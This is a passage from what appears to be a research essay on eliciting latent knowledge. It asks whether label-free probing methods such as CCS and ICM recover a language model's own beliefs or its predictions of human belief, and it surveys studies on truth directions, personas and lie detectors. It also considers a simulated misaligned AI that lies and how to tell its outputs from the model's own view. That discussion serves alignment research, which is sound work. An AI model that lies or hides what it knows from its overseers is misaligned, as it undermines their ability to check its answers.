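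The wording of an ordinary prompt can also change what is prominent. On the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes became more accurate when the prompt began with an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths, though the other models did not clearly show this pattern. A probe that read the model's knowledge should not have needed the instruction, which may have made an informed person's view more prominent than the popular one.

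### Whether stricter logic would expose human belief

One objection to the second premise is that people contradict themselves. But CCS compares a statement only with its direct negation, and most people don't assert both. A stricter search could add requirements that human beliefs might fail, such as that "A and B" never be more probable than A, or that the answers to many related questions be consistent with each other.

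Some features that track human belief would be logically inconsistent. Suppose three curators disagree about a painting. One thinks it is original and undamaged, another thinks it is original but damaged, and the third thinks it is an undamaged copy. Two believe it is original and two believe it is undamaged, but only one believes both. A feature that recorded the majority's answer to each question separately would break the rule for "and", even though each curator is consistent.

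But a model could represent a tidied-up version of people's views. To predict a long article, for example, it may help to have a stable picture of the world as the author sees it, and to work out from that picture what the author would say about each point. Let $Q$ stand for the probabilities in the author's world, as $P$ does for those in the model's own. Then

$$Q(A)+Q(\text{not } A)=1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(A \text{ and } B)\leq Q(A)$$

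because every probability distribution has these properties, including one that describes the world wrongly. The human simulator in the SmartVault is a case of this, since its answers stay consistent even after a thief has fooled the person it imitates.

Making a set of beliefs consistent can correct some mistakes. The museum's staff might know that the lift's cable is frayed, and that a lift with a frayed cable is unsafe, without having concluded that the lift is unsafe. A consistent version of their beliefs would include that conclusion. It would still include the belief that the forged painting is the original, because the staff do not know about the change in weight and none of their other beliefs contradict this one. Consistency can therefore remove errors of reasoning but not errors that come from missing evidence. A model that has more evidence than its overseers would differ from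 them mainly where they lack that evidence.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to face the same difficulty. They think powerful models will be able to simulate other agents' beliefs, and that these beliefs will have whatever consistency properties researchers add to the search. Researchers disagree about how many such features there would be, but the argument requires only one.

### Labels that predict one another

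Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the label-free method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, has a second requirement besides logic. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}\right) - I(D)$$

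The sum measures mutual predictability. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model $\theta$ assigns to one label given all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty for contradictions. Without the penalty, giving every statement the same label could earn a high score.

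There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm builds one up. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. To recover from a poor start, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often when the drop is large or the search is further along. Finally, researchers train or prompt the model with the finished labels.

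The results were much better than those of CCS. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models on new examples, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics and 70 billion for the rest.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Judge answers to questions about misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
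| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human raters' labels) | 53.0% |
| Choose the blog post that a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | – |

The researchers also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

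Much simpler methods can get most of this benefit. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had a model label some examples, put those labels into the prompt for the next round, and removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones. They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On the task of choosing the better reply, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

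### Whether the argument reaches this method

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents mutual predictability as an answer to the problem that many features satisfy CCS, but it solves only part of the problem. The two theorems do not apply to mutual predictability, because reversing an arbitrary half of the labels would usually make them harder to predict from one another. However, popular beliefs can also be predicted from one another. For example, someone who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is more likely than a botanist to deny that bananas are berries.

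We can see the effect by scoring just those two questions, with invented numbers. Suppose the pretrained model gives a probability of 0.5 to the two popular answers together, 0.4 to the two correct answers together, and 0.05 to each of the two mixtures. Given one popular answer, the other has a probability of $0.5/0.55 \approx 0.91$. Given one correct answer, the other has a probability of $0.4/0.45 \approx 0.89$. Adding the logarithms for both questions gives these scores:

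| Labels | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|
| Both popular answers | −0.19 |
| Both correct answers | −0.24 |
| One of each | −4.60 |

CCS would score all of these equally. ICM scores the mixtures much lower than the two coherent views, and scores the popular answers slightly higher than the correct ones. If the 0.5 and the 0.4 were swapped, the correct answers would score slightly higher. ICM's choice between the two coherent views therefore depends on the pretrained model's probabilities, which come from text that people wrote.

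In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the log of the joint probability a model gives to a set of answers, and they treat ICM as a close variant of maximizing it. They argue that the method needs no new labels because what the model learned in pretraining already provides supervision. They therefore reject the worry that it could settle on any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, since most of these contradict the training data and so start with a low score.

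That reply works well for fringe beliefs, but less well for a mistake that most of the training text repeats. Qiu and colleagues expect stronger reasoning to uncover contradictions that are not obvious from the text, but they leave open whether the available signals determine a single answer.

Two of the ICM results seem to count against the argument. One is that ICM did almost as well as correct labels on questions about misconceptions, which many people get wrong. However, Shrivastava and colleagues found that its consistency check on this dataset used the answer key. The check required all the correct answers to a question to share one label and all the incorrect answers to share the other, so a single obvious answer could determine the other labels. In the original ablation, accuracy fell only moderately without the check, so the leak probably does not explain the whole result. But people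 have written corrections of these misconceptions, so a model could also do well by predicting what an informed person believes.

The blog posts are a better test, because the human annotators were right only about 60% of the time and ICM reached about 80%. A method that returned the annotators' guesses could not have done this, so the result is evidence that ICM can exceed its overseers' accuracy. Still, guesses that are barely better than chance may not form a coherent rival view the way a shared, confident mistake does. The researchers also built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing made that preference salient to the model. It would presumably also miss the model's own belief where another view was more salient.

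*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) provides direct evidence that ICM can recover what a group of people thinks. The researchers told a model to answer surveys as people from a given country or American political group would, and used ICM to label examples for it. The model then predicted the majority answer in each country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples had real survey answers. For the political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When the labels were equally accurate but less coherent, the model scored about eight points lower on both surveys. ICM produced no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or political independents.

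These results also support the idea that ICM produces a tidied-up version of a group's opinion. When Mahbub and colleagues asked the model separately about two answers that exclude each other, it contradicted itself less often with ICM's examples than with real survey answers.

The surveys were largely about values and policies, though, and the prompt specified whose views to give. The experiment shows that group opinion can satisfy ICM, but not that ICM would return group opinion when someone wants the truth. Canavan and colleagues came closer to testing this with a related method that needs less compute. Its labels followed the political leaning of statements more closely than their accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

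## Whether present models hold the two separately

A search for consistency could find a prediction of human belief instead of the model's own view, but only if the model contains such a prediction. To show that a model holds both, an experimenter needs questions on which the two differ. Ideally, the experimenter could then read both answers from the activations for the same text, and change one without changing the other.

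The choice of questions determines which human views an experiment can rule out. The model is right in all three of these invented cases:

| Question | Popular belief | Expert belief | Model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do people use only a tenth of their brains? | Yes | No | No |
| Is this program safe to connect to the internet? (It has a flaw that nobody has noticed.) | Yes | Yes | No |

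The question about brains can show that a model isn't just repeating popular belief, but only the question about the program can separate the model's own view from informed opinion. Existing experiments rarely include questions like the one about the program. In most of them, either the prompt states the truth or informed people already accept it.

### Anna's cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave language models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". After a few worked examples, the models mostly got both right, and the researchers looked for where in the network the two answers separate.

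The method was to copy part of the model's activations from one text into another and see whether the answer changed. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue in the first text and red in the second. If copying a few directions from the second text into the first changes the answer from "blue" to "red", those directions control which colour the model gives.

The directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, and vice versa. They had 95% as much effect on the other question as on their own in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, 89% in a Mistral model with 7 billion, and 87% in an OLMo model with 7 billion. Steele and colleagues call this set of directions a value slot. It holds a colour but no tag marking it as Anna's belief or as the truth.

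The separation happens at the end of the question. When the text ended with "The cup is", the models usually gave the real colour. The researchers then copied in a different small set of directions from a text about someone's belief about another object, in another colour. In every case, the answer changed to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour in the other text. The copied directions therefore selected which answer to read without supplying the answer. Another set of directions selected reality, and in the main results neither set had more than 20% of its effect when used for the other's purpose. Removing the belief-selecting directions from the OLMo model cut its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, while removing random directions changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions in its ordinary computation.

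Smaller models had trouble with a related task. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. Three models with about 3 billion parameters either did poorly or gave answers that depended on the order of the sentences. Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered correctly in either order. For the 7-billion Qwen model, changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. Qwen was the only family that showed the jump between sizes, and worked examples in the prompt also affected the results. The jump may partly reflect how well the prompt brought out an ability the smaller models already had.

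These results make it less likely that a model has one "truth" direction that works everywhere. The value slot contains a colour, so a probe there would show what colour someone attributes to the cup, but not whether they are right. A probe at the end of the question would come after the selection, and its reading could depend on the wording. Contrast pairs about what Anna thinks might yield a consistent probe for her beliefs, and plain questions might yield one for reality. The models treated plain questions as questions about reality, which is somewhat encouraging.

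A probe trained with labels on the activations at the colour word also identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. Those activations therefore encode the distinction, even though the value slot that controls the answer does not.

An earlier paper, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), trained linear probes to read beliefs from different characters' points of view. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, these probes could read a character's false belief separately from what was actually true. Shifting the model's activations along the probes' directions changed its performance on belief tasks, including tasks the probes weren't trained on.

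In all of these experiments, the text supplies both the truth and the belief, so a model can succeed by keeping track of who said what in a story. It may also keep its general knowledge separate from its predictions of what people believe, but the experiments don't test that.

### When the user holds the false belief

Some behavioural results seem to show that models confuse belief with fact. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested 15 models on 13,000 questions. In some questions, a user stated a false belief and asked whether they held it. The right answer is "yes", even though the belief is false, but the models gave that answer only 54.4% of the time. They did so 80.7% of the time when the false belief belonged to a third person.

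A later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covered 24 models. The newest were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones but still had difficulty with sentences that began "I believe that", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*.

This is weak evidence that the models fail to represent the two separately, and the answers alone can't settle whether they do. Developers train assistants to correct users, so an assistant might answer the question of fact while also representing what the user believes. The higher score for third parties fits this explanation, because a model that could not represent a false belief at all should do about equally badly whoever holds it.

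### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A better experiment relies on facts that the model knows and the prompt doesn't state. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built one by training models to make mistakes. They took eight base models and 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 trained models. If the prompt contained the name Alice, the training rewarded correct answers. If it contained the name Bob, the training rewarded answers that followed a fixed wrong rule. For example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. (This Alice is always right, unlike the Alice whose opinions Farquhar and colleagues put into their prompts.)

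The researchers then trained probes with correct labels on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe on a scale where 0% meant doing no better than a probe for Bob's wrong answers and 100% meant doing as well as a probe for the truth on Alice's questions. The best kind of probe reached 89%. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it reached 75%. Probes on the middle layers were the most reliable, while those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give.

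One set of questions comes close to testing whether a model separates its own belief from its prediction of someone else's. Each question was whether Bob thinks a given city is in the Northern hemisphere, and Bob was often wrong because he judged by longitude. A probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached 92% on Bob's hard ones. Its output mostly reflected the city's actual location, even though the questions were about Bob's belief.

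CCS reached 54% after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when the researchers used it as intended and trained it on all the questions, with Alice's and Bob's mixed together. A method based on PCA fell from 54% to 36%. The models clearly had information about the truth for Bob's questions, since a probe trained on those questions with correct labels reached 98%. So the models held the truth alongside the wrong answer, but these label-free methods could not reliably find it.

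The models were small by present standards, with at most 12 billion parameters. Bob is also a very simple stand-in for a human, because the model can produce his answers by applying one rule whenever his name appears. A prediction of what real people believe draws on everything they have written and may be much harder to separate from the model's own view.

### Personas with false beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used personas that models had learned from training text: ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed and others, on similar topics, that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. A probe should score both kinds of falsehood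 about equally if it tracks truth by modern standards, but score the believed ones higher if it follows the persona.

The researchers put the scores on a scale where the average false statement has a score of 0 and the average true statement has a score of 1. They also challenged the model on each claim and checked whether it used the claim in later reasoning. These are the results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

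| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training uses answers and self-descriptions that fit a written description of the persona's voice and worldview. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly on many other subjects. The training here used harmful medical advice and involved no historical persona. The probe shift for emergent misalignment is for false statements that deny atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the other two emergent misalignment figures cover a wider range of false statements.

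For a persona induced only by a prompt, the main result is measured on a different scale, as the change in score for falsehoods the persona would believe minus the change for falsehoods it would reject. The difference was +0.86 for prompting and +0.93 for fine-tuning, so both methods affected the two kinds of falsehood differently. But most of the effect came from the believed falsehoods losing less of their score, and the scores of the two kinds stayed close together. Prompting and fine-tuning therefore mostly changed the model's output, while character training and emergent misalignment also changed which statements the probe classified as true.

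Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to tell falsehoods that a persona would believe from those it would reject. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is only weak evidence of two separate features, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The second probe might also have detected something other than belief, such as how old-fashioned a statement sounds.

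Other probes were less reliable when a persona's belief conflicted with the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes from earlier work on 8,916 answers from three models, some given as a normal assistant and some as characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. A probe's score was how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama 3.3, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers all followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones all followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character's prompt, two of these probes fell to 0.44 and 0.33.

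In another of their tests, the prompt gave a character a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it. Four of the earlier probes still separated true from false answers almost perfectly. Four others scored between 0.62 and 0.79, which suggests that the character's belief partly influenced their output. A new linear probe scored 1.00 here and 0.98 on the answers that shared a character's prompt. Its training data included questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly, which separated truth from instruction-following and from the most likely answer.

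These results show that a linear probe trained on suitable labels can read the accepted truth while the model plays someone who denies it, but not that the probe reads the model's own belief. To make sure that the model knew each fact, von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which its normal answer disagreed with the accepted one. The test therefore contains no question on which the model's view differs from informed human opinion.

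*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dataset that uses the model's own answer as its reference point. The model first answers a science or mathematics question, and the dataset then adds a user who prefers either that answer or a different one. This separates the model's view from the user's, even when the model is wrong. However, the model's first answer could still be its prediction of what an expert would say.

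### What a truth direction may encode

Research on why models develop truth directions gives one reason to worry about the difference between truth and expert opinion. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next one better.

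They made this precise with an artificial language in which each text contains two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. With probability $\rho$, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from $|A|$ possible answers. Suppose the model has memorized the correct answers and now has to predict the second one. If it knows whether the text is truthful, it has no loss on truthful texts and a loss of $\log|A|$ on the others, which averages to

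$$L_{\text{knows}} = (1-\rho)\log|A|$$

If it doesn't know, it has to spread its probability over both possibilities. When $|A|$ is large, its average loss is about

$$L_{\text{does not know}} = -\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

The difference between the two is

$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

which is the uncertainty about whether the text is truthful. It is largest when half the texts are truthful, at one bit, and about 0.08 bits when 99% of them are. Even this small advantage was enough to produce a truth direction. A small network memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and a direction that separated truthful texts from random ones appeared after about 7,500.

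The behavior of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters fits this account. The probability it assigned to the correct answer to a factual question was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the model's activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again.

In the artificial language, the "true" answer is the most common one in the training texts. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth that real models encode in similar terms, as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. If a truth direction contains only that, it would mark a wrong answer as true when most writers give that answer. A probe could read this direction perfectly and still miss what the model worked out from other evidence.

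But the experiment does not show how a model treats a mistake that many people share, because the wrong answers in the artificial language were random and none was popular. In real text, a popular mistake may often appear alongside other mistakes, while the correction appears in more reliable documents. The same mechanism could then lead a model to mark the correction as true, even if the mistake is more common. Ravfogel and colleagues also present their mechanism as one of several that might produce truth directions.

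Some evidence suggests that truth probes track the model's own judgement rather than correctness. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the model's own answers. The probes' scores did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they predicted whether the model would retract it, as we would expect if they measure something the model relies on. This could be the model's own belief or its estimate of what most sources say, since either could be wrong.

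### Questions that experts get wrong

Models and most people differ on common misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) compared four models with earlier surveys, in which people believed 51% and 63% of the myths. With a neutral prompt, the models accepted 8% to 24%. Models can also estimate popular opinion when asked. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether most people would agree with various statements, and the models' predictions correlated with the share of people who agreed.

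A model's answer to a plain question about a psychology myth often differs from its prediction of what most people believe. But research has refuted these myths, so the model could also be giving the opinion it expects of a well-read psychologist.

Recent discoveries by AI systems, such as the flaw in OpenBSD, may not provide better questions, because a model might reach such an answer only after a long search. Before the search, its own view could well match the experts', and a probe applied to the question alone would then find no difference between the two.

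Chess is more promising, because an engine can judge a move without relying on human opinion. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human player with a given rating would make. Its parameters are the same at every rating, so the researchers could ask whether it still holds the information needed to find a good move while it predicts a weak player's mistake. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the engine's best move at higher ones.

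Probes could read 172 features of the position, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating. The network's final layer turns its activations into a move. Retraining only this layer to give the best move, instead of the player's likely move, raised accuracy on new positions at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on activations at the highest rating reached 80.0% at the lowest ratings. The activations therefore contained the information for a much better move while the network was predicting a weak player.

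However, no single readout recovered the better move in every kind of position. The researchers trained a separate final layer for each kind of threat, and on other kinds of threat these layers did worse on average than the original network, except at the lowest ratings. A model could therefore hold better answers than it gives without having one direction that marks them all as better.

A related network, Maia-3, also relies on different layers at different rating settings. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) measured which of the network's eight layers affected its choice of move as the rating setting was raised from 700 to 2500. For forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, the average depth of the computation increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers. A probe on one fixed layer might therefore detect the move more reliably for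 a player at one rating than for a player at another.

Even the chess experiments do not fully separate truth from informed opinion. Maia-2 learned from human games. Jiao and colleagues used only positions where the move it predicts for strong players is already the best one, so the better move in the model is also its prediction of what a strong human would play.

A network that plays better than any human would be a stronger test. *Chessformer* (2026) notes that superhuman engines often play very differently from people, and uses the same network design to strengthen an engine and to predict human moves, the latter with 57.1% accuracy. The two tasks use separate networks, so neither network has to represent both the best move and the likely human move. If a single network learned both tasks, researchers could choose positions where its own best move differs from the one it predicts for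 even the strongest humans. They could then run a label-free search on its activations and use an engine to check whether the search had found the network's own best move or its prediction of the human one.

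## Choosing the model's belief by where it is confident

If a model holds both its own belief and a prediction of human belief, a search for consistent features may return either one, and someone then has to work out which it is. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, proposed a way to do this in December 2022. He thought that in a model that knows more than people, CCS might well find what a human would say. He therefore wanted to collect all the candidates first and choose among them afterwards. The proposal rests on four hypotheses about future language models:

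1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features, meaning features that sort statements into true and false in a logically consistent way.
2. Researchers can find and list all of them with something like CCS.
3. One of them is the model's own belief.
4. Researchers can pick out that one without labels.

Burns argued for the first hypothesis by considering what is useful for a model to compute. On a random question, it may be useful to compute whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so, but it would rarely be useful to compute whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt is about him. The third hypothesis depends on a separate argument that strong models will represent the truth even where people can't check it. Burns called the hypotheses tentative and expected some of them to be wrong in some way.

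The fourth hypothesis is easier to satisfy if the list is short. Choosing one of $N$ candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two candidates need one bit, eight need three, and 1,024 need ten. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, and he thought even ten would probably not be very different.

### Searching for a second feature

CCS returns one probe at a time. To get another, Burns suggested training a new probe that also has a low CCS loss but whose answers are uncorrelated with those of the first, and then repeating this. One way to write the new loss is

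$$L_2 = L_{\text{CCS}}(p_2) + \lambda\,\rho(\tilde{p}_1, \tilde{p}_2)^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two probes' answers across all the questions, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize it.

This works best if the two features often disagree. Suppose both probes are fully confident, each answers "Yes" to half the questions, and they agree on a share $a$ of all the questions. The correlation is then $\rho = 2a - 1$. If they agree on half the questions, the correlation is zero and there is no penalty. But on ordinary questions, a model's belief and its prediction of human belief agree much more than half the time. At 90% agreement the correlation is 0.8, so the penalty would push the search away from the feature it is meant to find. The set of questions therefore has to include many on which people are wrong or have no opinion.

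Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried a related search based on an idea from Nora Belrose. It requires each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones:

$$\theta_n^{\top}\theta_k = 0 \quad \text{for all } k < n$$

Roger ran 20 rounds on UnifiedQA and on GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text, using datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, and less for UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that there were at least 20 good candidates for the model's belief. Combinations of good probes were often good too. If each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

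Burns replied that he had not claimed to find a unique direction and mainly wanted to know how many of the 20 were functionally equivalent. If they all sorted statements roughly the same way, he would count them as one. Perpendicular directions can sort statements similarly. Suppose two of the numbers in a model's activations both tend to be higher when a statement is true, each with its own random noise. A probe that uses only the first number is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, but they mostly give the same answers.

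Roger's accuracies show that at least the first two UnifiedQA probes were similar in this sense. If one probe is wrong on 8% of the questions and another on 9%, they can disagree on at most 17%, so they don't seem to represent two different views of the world. They might still disagree more on harder questions. Researchers could check this without labels by comparing the probes' answers.

In another test, Roger removed a single direction from the activations, the one that connects the average true statement to the average false one. New probes then did no better than guessing. Several features that agreed on these questions would give much the same result as a single truth feature, because once the true and false statements have the same average, a linear probe has very little left to separate them by.

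### How many views a model represents

Other critics expected far more candidates than Burns did. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, pointed out that language models are very good at role-play. A strong model might represent hundreds of viewpoints, such as those of a superhuman anarchist and a superhuman liberal, which would disagree in complicated ways, and most of them could be wrong. Huben granted that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted experimental evidence.

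Farquhar and colleagues also replied to the proposal directly. They argued that models can represent many features, and that the beliefs of other agents would be useful for predicting internet text. These include the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions.

The disagreement is partly about the word "consistently" in the first hypothesis. A model might work out an astrologer's view only when processing text from an astrology forum. It could then represent many views, as the critics expect, while a search on plain questions would find only a few, as Burns expects. The Alice experiments fit this picture, since probes found her opinion only after the prompt introduced her. But most real text has an author with views of their own, and a plain question may leave the model uncertain about who is speaking. It might then represent several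 possible speakers at once.

There is some reason to think that there are fewer views than speakers. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes work by Joshi and colleagues arguing that models sort personas into truthful and untruthful groups based on their training text. If so, a thousand reliable writers might share one feature.

More than one item on the list may also represent the truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer, appearing in earlier layers for factual questions and later ones for reasoning. Even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions and how well the probes worked on other data. A search at one layer with one prompt could therefore miss the model's belief about some subjects. If a model had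 separate features for ten subjects, and two views on each, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to combine them, and specifying one would already take ten bits.

Burns is right that a long list of candidates is not a problem in itself. Reliable answers to ten questions can narrow 1,024 candidates to one if each answer rules out half of those remaining. But the answers have to be right on questions people usually get wrong. If people supply the answers, their first mistake will rule out a candidate that answers correctly.

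A test without labels avoids that problem, but it has to be more accurate when the list of candidates is longer. Suppose a wrong candidate has a 1% chance of passing. With eight candidates, we should expect about 0.07 wrong ones to pass, so anything that passes is probably right. With ten bits there are 1,024 candidates, and we should expect about ten wrong ones to pass, so the test would have to be nearly perfect for ten bits to be manageable.

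### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns's test for separating the model's belief from predicted human belief uses questions that only a superhuman model can answer. A person would have to say "I don't know", so a feature for predicted human belief should give "Yes" and "No" about equal probability, while a feature for the model's own belief should strongly favor one answer.

The CCS loss can measure this difference. In the invented examples below, each pair of outputs adds up to one, so the loss equals the confidence term.

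| Question | Model's belief: "Yes" / "No" | Loss | Predicted human belief: "Yes" / "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this newly designed compound dissolve in water? (Nobody has any idea.) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Is the painting in Room 4 the original? (The staff don't know about the forgery.) | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Did the founder write the memoir? (The staff are sure, but the evidence is thin.) | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.0025 |

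On the question about the compound, the loss for predicted human belief is a hundred times higher. The difference would still be clear if only one question in ten were like this and both features were confident on the rest. The average loss for predicted human belief would be

$$0.9 \times 0.0025 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.02725$$

which is about eleven times the 0.0025 for the model's belief. With enough such questions, CCS might even favour the model's belief without a separate test.

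This method fails on the question about the painting. As a reader of the proposal objected, people can be confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant information. Someone may be deceiving them, or they may have missed a subtle fact that the model picked up. The two losses are then equal. The method does worse on the question about the memoir, where the model is rightly unsure and the staff are too confident, so choosing the more confident feature would give us the staff's opinion.

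Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion, use only those to identify the feature that represents the model's belief, and then read that feature on every other question, including the one about the painting. The objector agreed that this might work.

It's a good answer, but it requires the feature to mean the same thing on both kinds of question. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes' performance also varied with task complexity, which gives some reason to doubt this. The model also has to know the answers to questions that people can't answer. If it doesn't, both features should be near 50/50 and the test will not separate them.

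The test can also fail when the list of alternatives includes more than general human belief. An astrologer may be sure whether a couple will stay together, and a religious tradition may give definite answers to questions that scientists leave open. A model's prediction of what the astrologer would say could be much more confident than its own belief. The test works when the only alternative is the belief of someone who knows less than the model and is aware of it.

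A probe's confidence can also be an artefact of training. Roger found that CCS probes were often overconfident on new questions, and that they often marked both halves of a contrast pair as true or both as false. Their loss was sometimes higher than that of a probe that ignores the question. If such a probe gives the same output $p$ every time, its loss is

$$p^2 + (2p-1)^2$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.4$, where it is 0.2. A probe that does worse than this is making confident mistakes, so we can't treat its outputs as the model's degree of belief. Roger recommended more data or stronger regularization, which is a penalty on extreme probes.

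### When the rival is an AI that lies

Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI might know as much as the model itself, so both features would be confident on the hardest questions. He suggested looking for signs of lying instead.

Suppose we have found the model's belief and its prediction of the misaligned AI, but don't know which is which. Since the misaligned AI lies wherever the two disagree, we can mark those questions without knowing who is right:

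$$D(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two features give different answers to } q \\ 0 & \text{if they give the same answer} \end{cases}$$

We then train one probe to predict $D$ from the representations behind the first feature, and another to predict it from those behind the second. Burns assumed that the simulated liar lies deliberately and so has to keep track of when it is lying. If so, $D$ should be easier to predict from the liar's representations. For example, if the first probe predicts the disagreements with 85% accuracy and the second with 60%, the first feature probably belongs to the liar.

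Burns hoped researchers could force the simulation to be aware of its lies this way, but this is an assumption. A character might give false answers out of habit, without comparing them with the truth. A model might also anticipate lies when it works out its own belief, for instance if it expects someone to dispute the answer. And the two features may not have separate representations to compare. In experiments by Steele and colleagues, answers about Anna's belief and about reality passed through the same few directions.

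The lying test does not help with the forged painting either. The museum's staff believe it is the original, so a simulation of them has no lie to keep track of. Burns's two tests cover rivals who know that they are ignorant or lying, but not people who are honestly and confidently wrong.

### Methods in the 2026 stress tests

Two parts of Canavan and colleagues' experiments are relevant to Burns's proposal, although the researchers did not test it as he described it. They combined many predictors in the hope that one would track the truth, which is a partial test of listing features. They also asked questions with no definite answer, which tests whether a method's confidence is meaningful.

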